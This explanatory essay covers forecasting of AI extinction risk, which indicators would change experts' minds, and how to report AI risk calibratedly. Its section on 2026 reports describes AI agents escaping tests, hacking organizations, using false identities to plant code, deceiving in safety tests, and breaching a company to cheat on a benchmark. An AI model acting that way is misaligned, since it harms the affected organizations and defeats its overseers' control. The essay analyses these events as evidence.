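Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, or about elevenfold from 2023 to 2030. The condition applies to every two-year period, so if revenue grew only 90% between 2027 and 2029, the answer would be no even if revenue grew twentyfold by 2030. A slump could make the answer no before 2030, but we can't confirm a yes until then.

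The superforecasters gave continued doubling a 33% chance and said it would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.5 on average. The experts gave it a 17% chance and said it would multiply theirs by only 1.2. This resembles the earlier example, in which Anna doubted that AI would keep improving and so learned a lot from its growth, while Ben expected the growth and learned little. The match is imperfect because the experts thought continued doubling was less likely than the superforecasters did. They may have thought that dangerous AI does not depend on steady sales.

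At least some forecasters treat an industry trend as evidence of danger, and they stated in advance how much it would change their minds. But a score of 1.68% means they expect more than 98% of their uncertainty to remain. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may overvalue data on capabilities and investment when judging the risk of extinction. Their results support this better for the popular questions about capabilities than for the question about revenue, which ranked above most of the questions about alignment and harm among the superforecasters.

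### Eight weeks of argument

In the institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. The study followed the 2022 tournament, after which some readers suspected that participants had not understood one another's arguments. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

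This time the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarize the other side's case well. Even so, the median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

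The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

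People who disagree this strongly can't expect big reductions in their disagreement, so the small result of eight weeks' work is not surprising. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can't consistently think there is more than a 1.2% chance that evidence will ever raise her estimate to 10%, because 1.2% of 10% already accounts for the whole 0.12%. So she has to expect most future evidence to leave her about as sceptical as she is now. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if a single question were likely to settle the argument, the two sides would already disagree less.

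AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities, though often debated in public, were weak indicators. Both groups already expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

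The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Many sceptics are therefore better described as expecting slow danger than no danger. Several said that even a 1% risk was far too high.

### Different evidence for each side

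The sceptics' most informative questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned participants cared more about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding. *Conditional Trees* found a similar difference. The question about capable and aligned AI was the most informative for the experts, at 14.71%, but scored only 0.37% with the superforecasters. Both samples were very small and some people took part in both studies, so the second result only weakly confirms the first.

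If the pattern is real, the two sides can fail to persuade each other without either being stubborn, because each often offers evidence that the other doesn't consider important. A sceptic may not think another failed alignment method matters much, perhaps because he expects engineers to solve the problem when they need to. A worried researcher may not be reassured that no AI has yet helped to build a terrible weapon, because she never expected the danger to begin there.

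METR's tests are valuable because either result would matter to one of the groups. A finding that AI can survive and spread on its own would give sceptics the demonstration they ask for. The concerned group said it would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. That second commitment matters as much as the first because people who fear AI are often accused of being impossible to reassure.

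The same event can also move people in opposite directions. One reader of *Conditional Trees* asked why the experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI shut people out of services, when such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that in the other study, the concerned group would have lowered its estimates after a series of escalating disasters, mostly for that reason. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also prompt a reaction that makes the world safer. The question about a million deaths avoids this ambiguity by specifying that the response is poor.

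Waiting may help less than people hope. The experts' scores averaged 0.63% for questions with answers by 2030 and 5.9% for those with later deadlines. They expected to learn most of what they wanted to know after 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, companies may already have automated their research by then.

### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents did some of the things that participants had named. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed two more escapes on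 the day the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that used false identities to plant malicious code. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and reports that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of the UK institute's 122 test runs.

The table compares these events, and others since 2023, with the indicators.

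| Indicator | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | Probably met |
| Developers shut down an expensive power-seeking system | Partly met: agents have hacked, but it is unclear that a developer disabled one for that reason |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | The escapes do not establish this |
| Revenue doubles every two years | Undecided until 2030, unless growth falls short earlier |
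| AI shuts large numbers of people out of services | No known case on the required scale |
| AI kills over a million people, with a poor response | Not met |

The answer to the deception question would be yes under any of three conditions. An inquiry could find that an AI system from one of the top three companies may have deceived its developers or the people deploying it. A panel could conclude that such a system hid its plans and caused at least $10,000 of damage. Or a leading company could itself report that one of its best models behaved deceptively. Stokel-Walker reports on the British tests in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, and Anthropic has published its own assessment of the incident with the fake accounts. Those accounts deceived an outside programmer rather than Anthropic, so the third condition fits best. That condition is also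 very broad, since a single sentence in a company's safety report could satisfy it even if no one was harmed.

Power-seeking is harder to judge. The question lists hacking among the behaviors that count, but only if developers also try to disable or destroy a system that cost more than $5 million. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, but it is unclear whether that pause counts as trying to disable or destroy a system.

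The motive matters too. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models broke into a company's systems to cheat on a benchmark, and that nobody had told them not to. People who fear AI have long argued that a system with an ordinary goal may seek access and resources because these help with almost any goal. Hacking a company to do well on a test is a small, real example of this, which is the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for. It is much weaker evidence that AI would try to keep power, because cheating on a test requires only brief access to the answers.

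An escape alone would not settle the METR question, because an agent can break into a network and still stop working when its developer turns it off. In its October review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities, which would be a strange conclusion if it had found that they could survive on their own.

### Have people changed their minds as they said they would?

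The superforecasters gave a 32% chance that the answer to the deception question would be yes by 2030, and said that a yes would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction by 3.2 on average. The experts gave it 66% and would multiply theirs by 1.1. If the answer is now yes and everyone updates as they said they would, the superforecasters' average should rise from 0.25% to roughly 0.8%, and the experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%. The two groups would be closer by ratio, since the experts' average would be 23 times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but slightly further apart in percentage points, with the gap growing from 16.6 to 17.7.

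McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether they updated as they had predicted. Participants could be asked about deception sooner. A superforecaster whose estimate is still 0.25% might reply that the wording was broader than she realized, or that clumsy deception in a test is less alarming than the kind she had imagined. Either could be a good reason for not changing it, but would also mean her original answer was a poor guide to what would change her mind.

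In one early sign that the superforecasters' opinions can move, two of the seven raised their estimates about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two changed their minds because of events or because they had thought through the scenarios.

Narayanan and Kapoor publicly revised their views after the escapes, but they had not said beforehand how much an escape should change those views, so nobody can judge whether they revised them enough. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers a way to state this in advance. It invites the public to forecast four of the study's indicators, and the risk of extinction with and without each one.

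### Signs that both camps accept

In July 2025, people from the AI 2027 and "normal technology" camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan, Kapoor and two colleagues published in Asterisk that November, sets out what they agreed on. The essay is most useful for identifying observations that wouldn't settle the dispute, because an event that both camps expect can't show which of them is right.

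All the writers thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. By their own account, high scores on these tests should not make either camp more confident. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

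Embarrassing failures don't settle the dispute either. None of the writers would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. The escapes of 2026 are therefore better evidence about how careful companies are than about which camp is right.

They do agree on what would count against the normal-technology view. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. If companies build and deploy it within the next decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In November 2025 the AI 2027 writers' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Its absence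 in 2036 would therefore count against their forecasts, though each median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

An earlier and more useful sign is what happens when AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the camps' biggest disagreement, and predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as the need for real-world data, to limit the gains. If a company automates nearly all its research, only a modest speedup in progress would be evidence for their view, while a leap in capabilities within months would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's.

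Partial automation of research would be harder to interpret. A reader of the essay asked the AI 2027 writers whether AI would still count as a normal technology if it did 60–70% of the research tasks while people supplied the important ideas. Progress would be faster but not necessarily explosive, and both sides could claim to have expected it. They would need to agree in advance how to measure the speed-up and how large it must be to change minds.

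The value of this sign also depends on what people think would follow. The person in an earlier example gave automated research by 2030 a 40% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with it and 5% without it. For her, learning whether it happens is worth 7.9% of a perfect answer, more than any 2030 question in the table. It is worth nothing to someone who puts the risk at 2% either way, because he could accept that AI had stopped being a normal technology without becoming more afraid of it.

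Outsiders may also be unable to see the sign when it comes. METR thought AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the best evidence. The joint essay sets out a shared view that a secret acceleration would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results should reach the public quickly. It also describes joint work on measurements that could tell its two futures apart. Those measurements will need data that only the companies have.

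## Reporting risk without complacency or alarmism

Even if AI companies released those data, someone would have to explain them to people who will never read an evaluator's report, and the explanation could overstate or understate the danger. Alarmism is claiming more danger than the evidence supports, and complacency is claiming less, whatever the tone. A waiter can therefore shout at diners to leave a burning restaurant without being alarmist. A professor who calmly explains that AI will certainly kill everyone by 2035 is alarmist, because nobody has evidence that would justify "certainly". An official who announces that there is "no evidence" a new model could help terrorists is complacent if nobody has tested the model.

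A claim can also stop being alarmist when the evidence changes. In 2023 it would have been alarmist to write that AI agents were breaking into companies' networks without being told to, but after the summer of 2026 the same statement was factual news.

Weak evidence is compatible with many claims. For extinction from AI, a journalist can fairly report either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, as long as she says whose figure it is. It is misleading to report 0.38% as "forecasters see no danger" or 3% as "experts say AI could kill us all". The second claim is literally true, but it would be true at any probability above zero.

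People sometimes exaggerate a risk because they assume a small probability won't persuade anyone to act. But someone who thinks a 2% chance of disaster justifies a precaution can say that the disaster probably won't happen and that the precaution is worth taking anyway.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has spent decades on this problem. Its guidance to authors (Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010) gives fixed meanings to words for likelihood:

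| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, describes the authors' confidence in a finding. That confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

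The two scales measure different things. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. The estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads once, Laplace's rule raises the estimate to 50.05% for the first coin and 67% for the second. A reader who knows only that both estimates were 50% cannot tell which one would change more with new evidence.

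IPCC authors generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. Under that rule, a report on extinction from AI would describe the evidence as weak and give no probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. But readers would then supply their own probabilities.

The likelihood terms are also too broad for rare disasters, so writers need to give numbers for these risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million, and "unlikely" covers nearly every estimate that informed people have given for extinction from AI.

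Readers misunderstand verbal probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the official meanings, even when they could consult the table defining the terms. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (0–10%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning, though many still missed it.

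This kind of misreading weakens both the warning in "very likely" and the reassurance in "very unlikely". Harris and Corner (2011) found that people also read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Calling human extinction "unlikely" may therefore frighten readers more than the writer intended.

The AI field has no common scale of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly describes the strength of the evidence in ordinary prose. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closer in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), where it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. British intelligence agencies use that phrase for a probability of 95% or more. METR also separated likelihood from confidence in its October review of Anthropic's models.

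### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

*Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes laboratory experiments in which people who had braced for an electric shock that never came reacted less fearfully to the next threat. It is less clear whether this happens outside the laboratory. Most of the evidence on that question comes from American tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms.

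Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and found more casualties where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict how people responded to warnings. Residents also knew little about the rate and overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

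The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but modest, and forecasters would be foolish to eliminate false alarms if that meant missing tornadoes. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

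Weather forecasting offers a good argument for putting probabilities in AI warnings, although the comparison is loose. A tornado warning comes from one agency and proves right or wrong within the hour. AI warnings come from companies, campaigners and anonymous accounts, and nobody can show before 2100 that a warning about 2100 was false. Until then, the public may judge it by someone else's failed prediction about next month.

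### Fear, and something to do about it

Frightening messages can lead people to protect themselves or to stop thinking about the subject. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that the response depends on whether people believe they can do anything about the danger. According to her theory, people who believe they can't will try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

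Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totaling more than 27,000 people, mostly from health research. Frightening messages had a moderate effect (0.29 standard deviations), enough to move an average person past about 61% of those who had not received the message. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and the analysis found no circumstances in which they backfired. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria for including experiments and concluded that threats change behavior only when people feel able to respond, which also supports telling people what they can do.

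Giving readers a way to act on a warning is harder with AI than with smoking, because no individual can give up superintelligence as a smoker can give up cigarettes. A hospital can still update its encryption, and a voter can support incident reporting. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) carries the subtitle "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." That offers a response to the fear, but only governments can carry it out.

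Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked about their concerns. Catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

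This is strong evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers' worries. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, where time and space are limited and a hearing on rogue AI may well replace one on discrimination. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, so they didn't test the effect of reading such headlines for years.

### Warnings from people with something to sell

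In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (Erkan's Field Diary, 2026) quotes his post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety newsletter, September 2026) reports that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. The two judgments are compatible because he expects much more capable models. A report needs both to convey his concern about those future models without making today's chatbots sound deadly.

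Many commentators were unimpressed by the warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called them "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. He complained that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and that journalists seldom asked. *Erkan's Field Diary*, written by a media scholar, accepts that people like Coxon may be sincere, but thinks such statements still serve the companies and crowd out other subjects.

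Jones is right about the journalists. But he listed loss of control among the fears that have never "come to pass" in October, after agents from several companies had escaped their tests. He chose his other examples, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, because they were predictions that failed.

How much should Coxon's resignation change anyone's mind? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 3,000 employees, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if there is no danger. The chance of at least one such resignation is then:

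1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If real danger doubled each employee's chance of resigning, the chance of at least one resignation in a year would be 99.8%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05. Six or more resignations in a year would have a ratio of about 6.6, if the employees weren't copying one another. One resignation is therefore weak evidence, but what the person reports may be stronger. Coxon said that executives who sound measured in the press express real fear in private, which outsiders could not otherwise learn.

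Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so telling the public more about today's models would probably not close the gap. The staff may expect more because they know more about where the research is heading, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic and to own shares in it. The 91% figure measures expectations about capability, so a headline that presented it as insiders' fear would be wrong.

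AI companies have reasons both to warn and to reassure, since a warning can make a product look powerful and a reassurance can help to sell it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe.

Self-interest makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose a company with nothing to gain would issue a warning 70% of the time if a danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A warning would then be 7 times as likely if the danger were real. If warnings are also good publicity, the company might issue one 50% of the time when there is no danger, and the ratio falls from 7 to 1.4. A warning would still raise a 5% probability of danger to about 7%. Reassurance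 works the same way. If the company would call its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, its reassurance would lower the 5% probability only to about 4.2%.

A company's statements deserve more weight when it gives something up by acting on them or when outsiders can check them. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI gives up some sales by restricting access, so the restriction is better evidence than the announcement alone, although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also very good advertising. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat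 warning* (2026). The companies gave up less by signing the letter than OpenAI did by restricting Astra. Many readers would find the letter easier to assess if it had named a date and a level of damage.

### The encryption scare

In late November 2026, a rumor spread that unreleased AI research had cracked RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that people online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic kept silent until it published the research on November 30. The paper described a theoretical attack on a newer kind of encryption. Parekh quotes a New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who points out that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

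Two days later, the NSA (2026), the American agency responsible for codebreaking and secure communications, issued a more substantial warning. It announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and said that these, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Both statements may be correct, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but the agencies did not explain this.

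Others were less careful. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA encryption. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. That doesn't strictly contradict Prince, since a break in some other system could be worse, but nobody reading his post could check his claim.

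On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The table sets out its contents.

| | Joint statement of December 5 |
|---|---|
| Disclosed | Researchers at each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet; the companies told the US government; both will move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now |
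| Withheld | The methods and exact dates of discovery; the names of the affected algorithms; how much time or computing power an attack would take |
| Described as not threatened | The US government's post-quantum standards (encryption designed to resist quantum computers); the public, for now |

The statement is not alarmist, and the companies had support for its central claim. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The decision to switch years early is more informative than the reassurance, because it is expensive and the companies would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were harmless.

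But "no immediate threat" means little to anyone with long-lived secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca identifies who should worry:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until an attack is practical

Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs 3 years to change its encryption. If an attack becomes practical in 10 years, the hospital is already late, even though the threat is not immediate. The hospital knows the first two figures, but the companies know more than anyone else about when an attack could become practical, and they did not give even a rough range.

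They had a good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers. In July, Anthropic could publish details of two other attacks because neither affected any systems in use, as its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that anyone could verify one of those attacks by running the code. No outsider could do that in December. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people panic when they lack solid information, and that governments should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. That seems a sensible compromise, because a cryptographer could tell a hospital how urgently to act without publishing the attack.

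The markets had mostly reacted before the joint statement appeared. On December 3 bitcoin fell by more than 12%, and Cloudflare's shares rose 11% before the market opened, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026). Cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week. After the joint statement, bitcoin rebounded at one point from about $41,400 to $44,600 but was still down about 25% for the week, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026).

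These prices are poor evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. Traders knew no more than anyone else about the algorithms, and many had borrowed to buy. In one day, exchanges forcibly closed $4.48 billion of bets, most of them on rising prices, which pushed prices down further. People with something to gain also spoke on both sides. Prince's company gained from the alarm. An analyst at the research firm Fundstrat reassured investors by correctly pointing out that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical threat to bitcoin, but Fundstrat's head of research chairs a company that holds a large stock of another cryptocurrency.

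Tufekci argues that AI companies profit from such panics, though she says she cannot prove that they engineer them. She adds that truly worried companies could slow down on their own. But the race models suggest that a company may be sincerely worried and still keep going because its rivals will. Her complaint about Anthropic's silence is stronger, because the company could have ended the RSA rumor with one sentence, without revealing anything about its paper.

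Sabin fears that people will ignore the next warning, and lists earlier scares, including software flaws in October that proved harder to exploit than people first thought. The tornado studies suggest that this fear is reasonable but easy to overstate. It would also be a mistake to count the December findings as false alarms merely because no catastrophe followed that week. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) avoided both alarmism and complacency. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still told businesses to switch quickly.

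### One trend in three sentences

METR's time horizons, which have been doubling every few months, are a good subject for practice because people use them to support almost anything. An alarmist might write:

> AI's abilities are doubling every few months, so humanity will lose control of it within two years.

A complacent writer might reply:

> AI is only getting better at artificial tests, so its progress is no reason to worry.

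Both start from something true. The alarmist then treats software tasks as "abilities" in general, and gives a date for losing control that no measurement of time horizons could supply. The complacent writer is right that the tests are tidier than real work, but the same kind of progress has appeared in tests of hacking, and AI agents have since broken into real companies. A calibrated version might be:

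> The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months (high confidence) and is likely (66–100%) to keep growing quickly over the next year. This makes serious cyberattacks more likely unless defenses improve as fast, but it is weak evidence about human extinction. Informed people's estimates of the probability of extinction range from well under 1% to more than 10%.

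The word "likely" is a judgment, and another writer might defend a different range. But the passage separates the measurement from the forecast, covers two dangers instead of one, and shows where experts disagree. It is far too long for a headline, so an editor could use "AI is getting better at software fast, and cyberattacks are the nearest danger" and put the numbers in the first paragraph.
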